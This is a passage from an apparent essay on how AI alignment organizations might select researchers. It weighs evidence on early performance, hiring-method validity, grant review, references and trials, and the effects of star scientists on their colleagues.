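In a *Science* review, *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) argue that early stars and later stars are mostly different people. They brought together 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers in fields including science, music, chess and sport. Nearly 90 percent of the people were different between junior and senior international athletes, between the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the adult top ten, and between top secondary-school students and later top university students.

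The 90 percent figure depends on how Güllich and colleagues measure overlap. In sport, about 18 percent of junior internationals later competed at that level as adults, and about 28 percent of adult internationals had been junior internationals. If 18 of 100 juniors succeed as adults and make up 28 percent of the adult group, that group has 64 members. The two groups together contain 146 people, of whom 18, or 12 percent, belong to both. With only 64 adult places, at least 36 of the juniors would miss out, however well early success predicted later success.

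An employer needs to compare a top junior's chance of success with everyone else's. Suppose 1 percent of 100,000 young athletes become junior internationals and the 18 and 28 percent figures hold.

| | Athletes | Later compete internationally as adults | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior internationals | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |
| Everyone else | 99,000 | 463 | 0.5% |

Top juniors are 38 times as likely to succeed as the other group, even though 72 percent of the successful adults come from that group. The example is realistic, because the table's figures give an odds ratio of 47, close to the 49 that Güllich and colleagues report from samples totalling 1.8 million athletes.

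In a blog post excerpted on Bubbles, an aggregator, Alex Dimakis accused the review of the base-rate fallacy, or ignoring how rare success is in the group used for comparison. This is partly unfair, since the review reports the odds ratio and explains why most top adults still come from the larger group. But its advice that "early top performance is not a sensible selection criterion" does not follow for someone with few places to fill. Giving ten places to top juniors would produce 1.8 adult internationals on average, compared with about 0.05 from giving them to other athletes at random.

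Güllich and colleagues suggest looking for young people with above-average but not top performance and experience in several disciplines. A selector would need evidence that more than 18 percent of such people succeed before preferring them. The review's advice makes more sense for a program that wants to reach most future champions, because a program that admits only top juniors will miss nearly three-quarters of them.

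### How selection can reverse a correlation

Güllich and colleagues also report that, among the very best adults, those at the highest level had performed worse when young than those just below them. They compared 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won. Early in their careers, the laureates' papers had ranked lower on citations than the nominees' papers.

Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes a critique by Michel Nivard, who replied that selection alone can create this pattern. Here is an invented population of 900 researchers, sorted by the quality of their early and later work.

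| Early work | Ordinary later work | Good later work | Outstanding later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Good | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Outstanding | 50 | 100 | 150 |

Of the 900 people, half of those whose early work was outstanding also did outstanding later work, compared with a third of those whose early work was good and a sixth of those whose early work was ordinary. Now suppose a committee nominates everyone whose work was outstanding in one period and at least good in the other. Of the 250 nominees with outstanding early work, 60 percent did outstanding later work. All 100 nominees with good early work did, because the committee would not have nominated them otherwise. Among the nominees, people with weaker early work therefore tended to do better later work, although the opposite is true among all 900 people.

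Güllich and colleagues had considered two statistical explanations, the narrow range of ability in an elite sample and regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the next time). They argued, reasonably, that neither fits a negative link. If a study selects people on adult performance alone, and both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 in the population shrinks to about 0.18 among the top 1 percent but stays positive. For selection to produce a reversal like the one in the table, early success must also help people get into the sample, as The Common Reader's *High performers are late bloomers* explains. This seems likely for Nobel nominees, whose early papers can contribute to their nomination.

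The explanation is less obvious for chess, where the review compared players ranked in the top three as adults with those ranked fourth to tenth. The top three had been rated 62 points lower at age 14, but the comparison covers only 24 players. Dropping out can also cause selection, since youngsters who start badly and do not improve tend to quit. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint, used simulations and long-term data from chess and athletics to show that selection alone can weaken or reverse early predictors. The result depended strongly on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the study defined the elite.

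The same doubt applies to the review's finding about breadth. German Nobel laureates had more experience of other disciplines than winners of the country's highest national science award, and took longer to get their first professorship. This is weak grounds for an employer to prefer slow starters with varied careers, because the finding compares 45 laureates with 307 other eminent scientists, a group very unlike applicants for alignment jobs. Güllich and colleagues also report that better early performance predicts better later performance among young people and among adults below world class.

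### Judging a 25-year-old applicant

Short records are normal in alignment. The two counts of the field imply that at least 700 of its roughly 1,100 members in 2025 had joined since 2022. A typical young applicant might have three papers, perhaps all written with the same mentor.

The correlation of 0.49 for three papers is optimistic for such a person, because the Q model uses citations ten years after publication. A paper a year or two old has only its earliest citations, which depend more on how well known the authors are. Sinatra and colleagues found that leaving out any one collaborator made little difference to Q, but they studied people with long careers and many co-authors. An employer should ask an applicant's mentor which ideas were the applicant's own.

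Whether a young applicant has written a famous paper is weak evidence either way. Under the random-impact rule, someone who will write 50 papers has only a 6 percent chance that the best is among the first three. Based on the variances from the physics data, if an applicant's only paper drew ten times the usual number of citations, their later papers should typically draw about 1.5 times the usual number. For an applicant with three such papers, the figure is about 2.5 times.

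Consistency therefore matters more than total citations. One applicant might have three papers that each drew three times the usual number of citations, while another has one paper at ten times the usual number and two at the usual number. The second applicant has more citations in total, 12 times the usual count for one paper compared with 9, but the first has the higher expected Q.

This evidence does not justify paying a young researcher a very large salary on the strength of publications alone. In a field like the one Sinatra and colleagues studied, the candidate who looks best out of a hundred would be worth about 2.6 times the median candidate after three papers, and about four times after 20. A two-year contract that produced four more papers would raise the correlation between a researcher's record and later citations from 0.49 to 0.60, provided the employer could judge the papers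 without waiting ten years for citations.

An experienced scientist moving into alignment from another field may be a safer hire than a 25-year-old with an impressive fellowship project. Someone with 20 physics papers gives an employer far more evidence about their Q, and many of those papers will be old enough to judge. It is unclear whether their Q would stay the same in alignment, because the evidence that Q is stable comes from physicists who kept publishing in physics journals.

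## How well hiring procedures pick researchers

A young applicant's first few papers only weakly predict the later ones, so employers also use interviews, tests, references and trial periods. Psychologists have spent about a century measuring how well such methods predict performance in ordinary jobs, and research funders have decades of records that show how well expert panels pick promising projects. Both kinds of evidence show that selection does modestly better than chance. It is least accurate among candidates who all look good, which is where alignment organizations most need it.

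### What a correlation of 0.4 means for one hire

The best single hiring methods have a selection validity of about 0.4, so their scores account for about 16 percent (0.4 squared) of the variation in later performance. Of two random applicants, the one with the higher score will turn out to be the better performer about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

An assessment leaves much uncertainty about any one expensive hire. Suppose researchers' output is lognormally distributed with a sigma of 1, and an assessment with a validity of 0.4 (its correlation with log output) puts a candidate at the 99th percentile. That candidate will typically produce about two and a half times as much as the median researcher. But they have a 16 percent chance of producing less than the median researcher, and only a 6 percent chance of being in the top 1 percent.

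### Interviews, work samples and ability tests

For more than twenty years, employers and psychologists took their figures from Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, which summarized 85 years of research on 19 methods, from ability tests to handwriting analysis. They also gave a formula for what a method is worth:

gain per hire = validity × spread of output × average score of those hired.

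The spread is the standard deviation of output, and the average score is the number of standard deviations above the typical applicant's score. Doubling the validity doubles the gain.

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) then lowered most of the figures. In the table, a structured interview asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers by fixed rules, and a work sample is a test in which candidates do part of the job.

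| Method | 1998 validity | Revised validity | Times in 100 that the better scorer of two is the better performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56 |

Part of the fall comes from newer data, but much of it comes from a smaller statistical adjustment. A company can usually compare test scores with performance only for the people it hired, whose scores vary less than those of all applicants. This range restriction lowers the correlation, so researchers scale it up to estimate the correlation among applicants. Earlier summaries took the size of the adjustment from studies that had tested applicants and applied it to every study. But about 80 percent of the studies had tested existing employees, whom the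 company had hired by some other method.

Hiring people on a test narrows the range of its scores far more than hiring them on something else does. If a company hires the better half of its applicants by their test scores, the spread of scores is 40 percent smaller among the people hired than among all applicants. If it uses a method that has a correlation of 0.5 or less with the test, the spread is at most about 10 percent smaller, unless the company is extremely selective. Correcting for the narrower range would raise an observed correlation of 0.25 between test scores and job performance to 0.40 in the first case but only to 0.27 in the second.

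Schmidt and Hunter estimated that the standard deviation of output in managerial and professional jobs is 48 percent of average output. By their formula, a company that hires the top tenth of applicants on an ability test would gain about 43 percent in output per hire under the old validity estimate, but 26 percent under the revised one.

Not everyone accepts the revision. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, describe conditions in which range restriction matters among existing employees. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett's team replies that they favor adjusting whenever the information exists, but that the original studies seldom record how the company had hired its staff. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, agree that the old figures for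 ability tests were too high, and trace the error to comparing staff with national norms instead of with actual applicants. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, still maintain that the evidence supports using the tests. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts the validity of ability tests at only 0.22 in data from this century.

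This argument matters less to alignment organizations than to most employers, because their applicants have usually passed several academic filters that reward the same ability. The ranking of the other methods matters more. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) finds that methods built around the particular job now rank above general tests of ability and personality. The validity of structured interviews depends heavily on their design. It ranges from about 0.18 in the weaker cases to 0.66 in the stronger ones, so a hastily written interview may have less than half the average validity. Combining methods also helps. Six methods together, including structured interviews, integrity tests and ability tests, have a validity of about 0.61, and dropping the ability test lowers it only to 0.56.

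None of these figures comes from alignment research, and none comes mainly from research jobs of any kind. Most of the studies used supervisors' ratings to measure performance, and Schmidt and Hunter said that their conclusions applied mainly to jobs of medium complexity. Supervisors' ratings may distinguish reliable colleagues from unreliable ones but miss that one researcher's idea was worth fifty of another's. An alignment organization could check its own procedures, but range restriction would affect its results too. If its interviews had a validity of 0.4 among all applicants and it hired only the top-scoring tenth, the correlation between interview scores and performance among its staff would be about 0.18, and it might wrongly conclude that the interviews were useless.

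### Panels that score research proposals

Grant review is closer to hiring researchers, because experts judge a plan and the researcher behind it, and the results appear years later. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, gives each proposal a percentile score, where 0 is the best, and mostly funds proposals in order of score until the money runs out.

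Among 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, a reviewer score ten points worse was associated with about 7 percent fewer publications and 15 percent fewer citations, even between applicants with similar publication records, past grants, career stages and institutions. The gap was larger for papers in the most cited 0.1 percent, at about 22 percent. So the reviewers had found something in the proposals that the applicants' records did not show.

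Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed 102,740 NIH grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. The scores explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations, a correlation of about 0.09. If one grant came from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, choosing the one with the better score would pick the more cited grant 54 times in 100. Only grants with scores of 2 or better clearly drew more citations than the rest. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17 percent produced no citations.

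The two results come from the same data and do not conflict. Range restriction again explains part of the difference. An assessment that has a correlation of 0.4 with results among all applicants has a correlation of only about 0.2 among the top-scoring fifth. The two analyses also measured different things. In Fang and colleagues' figures, a score one percentile point better goes with about ten more citations, so a proposal scored 5 would receive nearly 100 more citations on average than one scored 15. Half of the grants in their sample had fewer than 128. But individual grants vary so widely around those averages that the scores explain almost none of the variation.

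The number of decisions a decision-maker makes determines which of these results should worry them. The NIH funds thousands of grants a year, so its overall results will be close to the average gain, whereas the results of an alignment non-profit that hires two researchers a year will mostly depend on chance.

Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the best 20 percent of proposals and award money among them at random or according to the funder's priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council used a lottery for one of its grant programs. *Research Funding* makes the case at greater length, citing two smaller NIH studies, one of more than 400 grants and one of 1,492, that found no correlation between scores and productivity. For hiring, I would take the point about effort more seriously than the lottery. Once a shortlist contains only plausible people, another round of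 the same kind of interview is unlikely to show which of them are best, but an employer, unlike a grant panel, can work with them.

Expert judgement can also be biased against novel work. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues had 142 faculty members at a medical research university evaluate 150 grant proposals, randomly assigned. A proposal one standard deviation more novel ranked 4.5 percentile points lower. That penalty is small in the middle of the ranking, but if only one proposal in ten wins, it is enough to drop a proposal ranked 8 percent from the top below the cutoff. A panel of alignment researchers could well make the same mistake when judging someone with an unfamiliar agenda.

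### The program that rated inventions

The NIH data cover only funded proposals, so they provide little evidence about whether reviewers reject the right ones. A Canadian program provides a better test because it also followed up with the inventors it had discouraged. For a small fee, its analysts rated an invention on 37 factors, such as technical soundness and market demand, and advised the inventor whether to continue.

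In the forum discussion of Daniel and Todd's review, a reader wrote that 55 percent of the inventions with the highest rating achieved commercial success, compared with none of those with the lowest, and linked to Astebro and Gerchak (2001), in *Profitable Advice*. The results of the original survey, which interviewed 1,095 past clients by telephone, were less dramatic. Cummer (1998), who headed the center that ran the rating program, reported them in *Commercializing Inventions*. The last column below is a rough calculation that leaves out inventors who gave up, because the ratings persuaded many of them to do so.

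| Rating | Inventions | Reached any sales | Reached sales, among inventors who carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 24 | 25% | 27% |
| Promising, needs more data | 45 | 11% | 13% |
| Recommended, modest returns likely | 204 | 16% | 20% |
| Doubtful | 657 | 4% | 8% |
| Strongly advised to stop | 163 | 2% | 4% |

Six of the 24 inventions with the top rating reached sales. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 45 percent, so if the 55 percent figure is right, it must come from other data.

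The ratings were nonetheless informative. Among inventors who carried on, about 20 percent of those with one of the three favorable ratings reached sales, compared with 7 percent of those told to stop. But inventions with the second-best rating did worse than those with the third-best. And because the analysts discouraged so many people, they had advised against 30 of the 74 inventions that reached sales. Reaching sales is also a weak test of success. Of 63 inventions with recorded sales for 1995, 20 earned less than $5,000 and three earned more than $2.5 million, and the survey does not show whether the ratings predicted which inventions would earn more.

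### Fellowships that accept three in a hundred

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which relies on its author's unpublished data, reports that many alignment fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Schmidt and Hunter report that employers in general hire between 30 and 70 percent. Extreme selectivity raises the average quality of those accepted, but it also makes errors common. A program that accepts the top 3 percent of applicants on an assessment with a validity of 0.4 will admit only about one in seven of the applicants who would have turned out to be in the best 3 percent.

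The first stage probably does worse than 0.4. Some programs receive thousands of applications per cohort, and reviewers in AI safety report spending between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each. At five minutes each, 3,000 applications would take one person 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work.

A rejected applicant can apply elsewhere. If five programs judged applicants independently, each with a validity of 0.4, about half of the best 3 percent would get into at least one. Żurek proposes several inexpensive ways to help rejected applicants, such as telling them when they met the standard, letting near-misses skip the first round at another program, and sharing a database of promising candidates with their consent. These ideas would work best if programs passed on only good news, because a shared record of rejections could lead other programs to repeat one program's mistake.

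AI-written applications make the first stage even less informative. Recruiters interviewed in 2026 described résumés that matched the job advert too closely to be genuine, and applicants who could not discuss their listed experience on a call. One organization found that candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Essay questions used to reveal how clearly applicants thought and how much effort they would make, but they now reveal little of either because anyone can produce a polished answer in a minute. Employers have good reason to rely more on live conversations, supervised tests and people who have seen the candidate work.

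### References and trials

MATS found in its late 2025 interviews that hiring managers already rely most on people who have seen the candidate work. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

Schmidt and Hunter (1998) gave reference checks a validity of only 0.26, and warned that fear of lawsuits had since led many American employers to confirm little more than job titles and dates. But a frank conversation between two alignment researchers is more like what Schmidt and Hunter called peer ratings, in which colleagues judge one another's performance, and which had a validity of 0.49. That figure was never adjusted for range restriction, so the main objection to the 1998 numbers does not apply to it, though the underlying studies are old.

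Peer ratings usually average several colleagues' opinions, while a fellow often has one mentor. If the 0.49 came from averaging ten people's ratings, one colleague's rating would have a validity of about 0.36, and the average of three about 0.45. A fellowship could therefore improve its references by asking two other researchers who had worked closely with the fellow, as well as the mentor.

MATS's interviewees suggested that every fellow should leave with a standard evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. A common form would make it easier to compare fellows who had different mentors. Mentors could still overrate people they like and want to see employed, so the form should ask how the fellow ranks among everyone the mentor has supervised. Programs could also keep the ratings and compare them with fellows' later work to learn which mentors' ratings are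 reliable.

Some interviewees said that three-month trial projects were too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but lose most of the research. Longer and shorter trials suit different jobs. Four weeks may be enough to see whether an engineer can find their way around an unfamiliar codebase and work with the team. But if three months is too short to show whether someone will choose good problems without guidance, four weeks is also too short.

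Longer trials have limits too. Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of a job tryout, typically lasting six to eight months, at 0.44, and found that adding one to an ability test raised validity only from 0.51 to 0.58. By that standard, the rise from 0.5 to 0.7 in the earlier example of a half-year trial is optimistic. They also noticed that supervisors disliked dismissing mediocre people and gradually lowered their standards to avoid it. Fellowships largely avoid this problem because every place ends on a fixed date, and the employer must make an offer to keep someone.

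### Whom references miss

Hiring that relies on trusted references works badly for people no trusted person knows. These include researchers from other fields, people far from the few cities where alignment organizations cluster, and anyone who narrowly missed a fellowship. An experienced scientist with twenty good papers may have no referee whose name a hiring manager recognizes. Trials exclude some of the same people, since those with jobs, families or visa restrictions cannot easily spend days or weeks on site.

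Evaluators can also unintentionally mistake familiarity with the community for ability. In the 2026 interviews, five people on the hiring side described screening questions about values that rewarded knowing the community's vocabulary and having attended its events. People with government experience were told they would be too rigid for AI safety work. A referee may share these assumptions, and may more readily see good taste in people who like the referee's own research agenda. If most references come from the same hundred or so mentors, the field will take on the blind spots those mentors share.

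The case for references is that they draw on months of observation, which no interview can match, and that AI cannot easily fake them. Referees in a small field also risk their reputation if they recommend someone poor. With so few senior people free to supervise, an employer may reasonably prefer a candidate others can vouch for to a stranger who might be better. The arithmetic often supports this. Suppose references have a validity of 0.5 for 20 people the employer can ask about, and an open application has a validity of 0.3 for strangers of the same average quality. The top-rated of the 20 will on average be better than the top-rated of 100 strangers, and the open search would need more than 600 applicants to do as well.

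Some searches do attract that many, like the one that drew 670 applications, although plenty of those were presumably weak. The case for hiring through networks is also strongest for a single employer filling a single post, because the employer gets a good colleague and never finds out whom it missed. The field loses the work those people would have done, so funders could pay for a way in that does not depend on connections. For example, applicants could complete paid work samples that assessors score without seeing names or affiliations, and those who do well could get a short placement with a mentor. A capable applicant without connections would then have the reference that employers ask for.

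## What stars do for the people around them

Even a hiring procedure that perfectly predicted each candidate's own output would miss part of some candidates' value. A researcher can improve colleagues' work and attract good recruits, but can also discourage people with different ideas from working on the same problems. Economists have measured these effects by following scientists whose eminent colleagues died suddenly, lost their jobs or moved to another university.

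### Why stars' colleagues look so productive

People who work with stars tend to publish more than people who don't, but that doesn't show that the stars help them. Stars tend to choose productive collaborators. Rich departments also attract both stars and good colleagues, so the two would often be found together even if the stars didn't help their colleagues.

Suppose a star's coauthors each publish six papers a year and other researchers publish four. The whole gap could exist because the star chose coauthors who were already productive. Now suppose the star dies in an accident. Over the next few years, the coauthors' output falls from 6 papers a year to 5.7, while the output of equally productive researchers whose star coauthors are still alive rises from 6 to 6.1. The star therefore added 0.4 papers a year to each coauthor's output, or about 7 percent, which is less than the two-paper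 gap.

Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend if nobody had died. A sudden death makes the assumption plausible, because its timing has nothing to do with how the coauthors' research was going. A resignation is less informative, since people often leave a group that is already in decline.

### What collaborators lose when a star dies

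*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) began with 10,349 American life scientists whose citations, grants, patents or prizes put them in roughly the top 5 percent of their field. Of these, 112 had died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. The study followed the 5,267 medical school faculty members who had written papers with those 112 stars, and compared them with similar scientists whose star coauthors had lived.

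After a star died, the coauthors' output fell by about 8 percent, weighting each paper by how often its journal is cited. Excluding papers written with the star, it fell by about 5 percent. The loss became statistically significant only after three or four years, and the coauthors never recovered. Grief would probably have reduced their output immediately and then faded. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that it takes time to use up a star's last ideas, and that coauthors may not feel the absence until they next apply for a grant. When they repeated the analysis with invented dates of death for stars who had not died, they found no effect.

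Each star had about 47 of these coauthors. If each coauthor lost 5 to 8 percent of an average coauthor's output, together they lost the output of roughly two to four average coauthors. The stars had each published about 140 papers when they died, and the coauthors about 88, so a star's own output equaled that of about 1.6 coauthors. On these figures, a star added more through other people than through their own papers. But paper counts ignore quality, and the estimate of the total loss assumes that nobody else in the field made up for it, which later turned out to be wrong.

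Little of the benefit went to the star's employer. Only about 12 percent of the coauthors, fewer than six people, worked at the star's institution when the star died. Their combined loss in output equaled a quarter to a half of what one average coauthor produces.

Coauthors whose topics were most similar to the star's lost the most output. Azoulay and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the keywords on papers that the star and the coauthor had written separately. The quarter of coauthors with the most overlap lost about 17 percent of their output, compared with about 6 percent for the rest, although this difference was only just statistically significant. Neither working at the same institution nor the number of papers the two had written together made a detectable difference.

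Coauthors seem to have missed the star's ideas more than the star's influence. Those whose star had sat on government funding panels or held especially large grants did not lose more than others after the star's death, though the tests could not rule out every kind of influence, such as a word with a journal editor. Losses seemed larger after the deaths of heavily cited stars, at about 11 percent compared with 3 percent for other stars, but the evidence for this gap is weaker. Coauthors also seem to have needed some personal connection to benefit, since those who had only ever appeared with the star in the middle of an author list, where life scientists put minor contributors, lost nothing.

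The data cover only faculty members, so the estimate leaves out the doctoral students and junior researchers in the star's laboratory at the time of death, who may depend on the star most. It also misses what coauthors had already learned from the star, because they kept that knowledge after the death. However, the study does not measure the research time that stars give up to help colleagues.

### Productive stars and helpful ones

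Researchers often thank people who commented on a draft, supplied materials or helped with a technique. *Reconceptualizing Stars* (Oettl, 2012) used these acknowledgments in immunology papers to measure how helpful scientists were to others, then examined how the quality of coauthors' output changed after the deaths of 149 scientists. The table shows these changes relative to the change after the death of a scientist of average productivity and helpfulness.

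| Oettl's name for the type | Own output | Helpfulness | Change in quality of coauthors' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-star | High | High | −16% |
| Maven | Average | High | −14% |
| Lone wolf | High | Average | No clear change |

An employer who searched by publication record would rate the all-star and the lone wolf equally and overlook the maven. Yet the coauthors of mavens lost almost as much as those of all-stars. Both groups published about as many papers as before, but the quality of those papers fell, as measured by journals and citations.

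Coauthors lost more when the scientist who died had given conceptual help, such as criticism and advice, than when the scientist had shared materials or done technical work. A cell line can still be used after the scientist who shared it dies, and another laboratory can usually run a test, but it is harder to replace a colleague who sees what is wrong with an experiment before anyone runs it.

Acknowledgments are an imperfect measure. Authors may thank famous people to impress reviewers, and scientists who receive many thanks may differ from others in ways that Oettl could not observe. But if a candidate's name keeps appearing in the acknowledgments of other people's papers, an alignment organization can easily ask those authors what the candidate contributed. The answers would also give some evidence of the candidate's research taste, because advising well on someone else's project requires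 much the same judgement as choosing one's own.

### Which collaborators depend on a star

A collaborator can also be valuable for the people they know. In *Stars and Brokers*, Mohnen (2022) measured how much medical scientists relied on a star to connect them with researchers they could not otherwise reach, and concluded that this access to more distant knowledge was crucial to their productivity. Someone with many other contacts needs a star less. In a study of pharmacology, Khanna found that coauthors with larger networks lost less when a star died (described in *Stars as catalysts*, McHale, Harold and colleagues, 2022).

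In the newest study of star deaths, *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, Si and Wang (2026) followed 9,263 pairs of scientists, each including one of 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008. They measured how far apart the two scientists' expertise was by comparing the journals each had published in, leaving out joint papers. Two journals counted as close if they cited the same other journals.

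| Coauthors' papers | Closest 40% in expertise | Most distant 15% |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | −11% | −13.5% |
| Papers with above-average citations | −13% | −10% |
| Papers weighted by journal | −18% | No clear change |
| Top 15% of papers by citations | −11% | No clear change |

These changes are relative to coauthors at a middle distance, who published about as many papers after the death as before. Si and Wang think that a close coauthor shares the star's specialist knowledge and needs it for the best work, while a distant one relies on a skill that few other people nearby have, as a biologist might rely on the one statistician who understands the experiments. Losing that skill reduces the number of papers, but not noticeably the number of outstanding ones. Coauthors at a middle distance can more easily find a replacement.

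Only junior or less-cited coauthors showed clear differences of this kind. The differences were largest among people who had published with the star in the three years before the death. At the star's own institution, people with expertise far from the star's fared especially badly, while those with similar expertise showed no clear loss. Si and Wang suggest that colleagues with similar expertise had been competing with the star for laboratory space, students and internal funds, and gained some of these after the death.

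The evidence for the U-shaped pattern in the number of papers is suggestive. Si and Wang set the boundaries of the three groups after looking at the data, though other boundaries gave similar results. A formal test for a U shape was inconclusive. Si and Wang also selected scientists who had published more than 20 papers in a single year. Such scientists usually run large laboratories, and few people in alignment work that way.

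### Why the studies disagree

When the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities in 1933, some departments lost famous members and others lost nobody. In *Peer effects in science* (2011), Fabian Waldinger used the dismissals to study the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed. He found no sign that they produced less after losing colleagues, even outstanding ones.

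Waldinger's result conflicts less with the studies of deaths than it seems to. He looked at people in the same department, whereas the studies of deaths look at coauthors, most of whom worked somewhere else. Most members of a department work on different topics. In the university biology departments that Agrawal and colleagues studied, only about 9 percent of existing staff had ever cited the star who joined them. If 9 percent of a department lost 17 percent of their output and the rest lost nothing, the department's average would fall by 1.5 percent, which is hard to detect.

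Agrawal and colleagues point out that teams have become much more important in science since the 1930s, so a colleague's absence may now do more damage. The dismissed scientists' ideas also remained in the literature. *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Across Time and Space* tracked citations to work by 9,483 elite life scientists who changed institutions. Scientists at the old location kept citing a star's earlier articles almost as much as before the move. But patents from the old location cited the star's articles and patents less, which suggests that practical know-how depends more on having the person nearby.

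The estimates differ in size partly because they use different comparisons. Oettl's 16 percent is relative to coauthors of an ordinary scientist who died, and Si and Wang's 18 percent is relative to coauthors with moderately different expertise. The average loss of 8 percent in *Superstar Extinction* is relative to people whose star coauthors lived, so the other two figures don't contradict it.

According to McHale and colleagues, an earlier paper by Waldinger found that the dismissals did hurt the outcomes of doctoral students whose departments lost faculty. A professor whose colleague leaves still has a research program, but a student whose supervisor leaves may lose the person who helps choose the problem, reads every draft and writes the reference.

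### What happens when a star arrives

The effect of losing a star is indirect evidence of what hiring one adds. Agrawal and colleagues followed evolutionary biologists at 140 American and Canadian universities from 1980 to 2008. At 106 of them, the group hired a star (someone in the top tenth by citations) from elsewhere. After the star arrived, output per scientist rose by about 46 percent, excluding the star's own work.

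Most of the gain came from later recruits. Scientists who joined after the star had records about 64 percent stronger than those who had joined before. The existing staff as a whole produced no more than they had previously. Those who had cited the star's work roughly doubled their output, mainly by writing papers with the star. Everyone else's output fell by about 16 percent, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. The scientists who had cited the star had produced only about 6 percent of the existing staff's work, so doubling their output added little, and a real fall of 16 percent among the others would have more than offset it.

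A star who specializes in one topic could indirectly harm colleagues who study other topics. The best applicants will increasingly work on the star's topic, and if the department has a fixed number of posts, hiring them leaves those colleagues with fewer people in their own area to talk to and perhaps less money.

The results also depended heavily on how strong the department was to begin with. The table converts the study's estimates into percentages.

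| Change after a star arrived | Top 25 departments | Other departments |
|---|---|---|
| Output per scientist, without the star | −3% | +76% |
| Output per existing staff member | −46% | +9% |
| Strength of recruits' records | +55% | +217% |

A strong department already attracts good applicants, so one more famous name changes little. The fall among existing staff in the top departments is surprisingly large, and the star probably did not cause all of it. Agrawal and colleagues call their findings suggestive. A department might hire a star because it has just received a large donation, which would improve its output anyway. Two findings count against this explanation. Output did not start rising before the star came, and developmental biologists at the same universities did no better afterwards. But when the analysis let each department follow its own long-run trend, the gain shrank from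 46 to 22 percent. Stars may also negotiate for extra posts or bring people with them.

McHale and colleagues found smaller gains in Denmark, Ireland and New Zealand. They used more than 1.4 million publications from 1990 to 2017 and defined stars as the top 5 percent. Four years after a star arrived, the department's output, excluding the star's own, was 12 to 25 percent higher. To estimate the effect on existing staff, they compared each person with a very similar scientist in a department that had not hired a star. The staff's output rose by about 5 percent, and by considerably more for those who wrote with the star. This is about the size of the loss after a star's death, which makes both estimates more credible. In a department of 20, a 5 percent gain equals the output of one extra average scientist.

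Stars may do worse work after changing employers. Research on security analysts, which Agrawal and colleagues summarize, found that stars' performance dropped markedly after they joined a new firm. The drop was smaller if former team members came too, or if the new firm was better equipped. Analysts who joined an existing line of work also recovered faster than those who came to start a new one. An alignment organization that hires someone to open a new research area should therefore expect a slow start and consider hiring one or two of the person's collaborators.

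### One employer's gain and another's loss

Suppose two organizations each hire five of ten candidates, who produce 1 unit each on average. If the organizations split the talent evenly, each group of recruits produces 5 units. If one organization hires a star who attracts the best five candidates, its recruits produce 8 units and the other organization's produce 2. The organization with the star gets 60 percent more output from its recruits, but the total is still 10 units.

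Agrawal and colleagues think their results fit this account better than the idea that stars make science as a whole more productive. The typical recruit in their data had already been publishing elsewhere for nearly ten years, so most of what one department gained was lost by another. Waldinger later found the same mechanism in reverse. The scientists who stayed in Germany after 1933 were individually as productive as before, but the departments that had lost stars then recruited weaker people, and those departments' output fell a great deal.

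Bringing good people together can still produce a real gain if they do better work in each other's company. But in the earlier example based on Kremer's theory, pairing strong workers produced a gain of only about 8 percent, while the organization with the star would see a gain of 60 percent in its own figures.

A star who attracts recruits adds more to the field if they come from outside it. An engineer who leaves a product team to work with a well-known alignment researcher, for example, adds a person to alignment. Before paying for a star, a funder should find out whom the star is likely to attract and what those people would otherwise be doing. If most of them already work at other alignment organizations, hiring the star may mostly move people around within the field.

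### When a star keeps others out

A star's death can make room for other researchers. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared 3,076 narrow subfields, in which 452 eminent life scientists had worked before dying while still active, with similar subfields whose stars had lived. After a star's death, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21 percent, while the number by everyone else rose by nearly 9 percent. Collaborators had been writing only about a tenth of the papers, so the subfield as a whole published slightly more than before, though this rise was not statistically significant.

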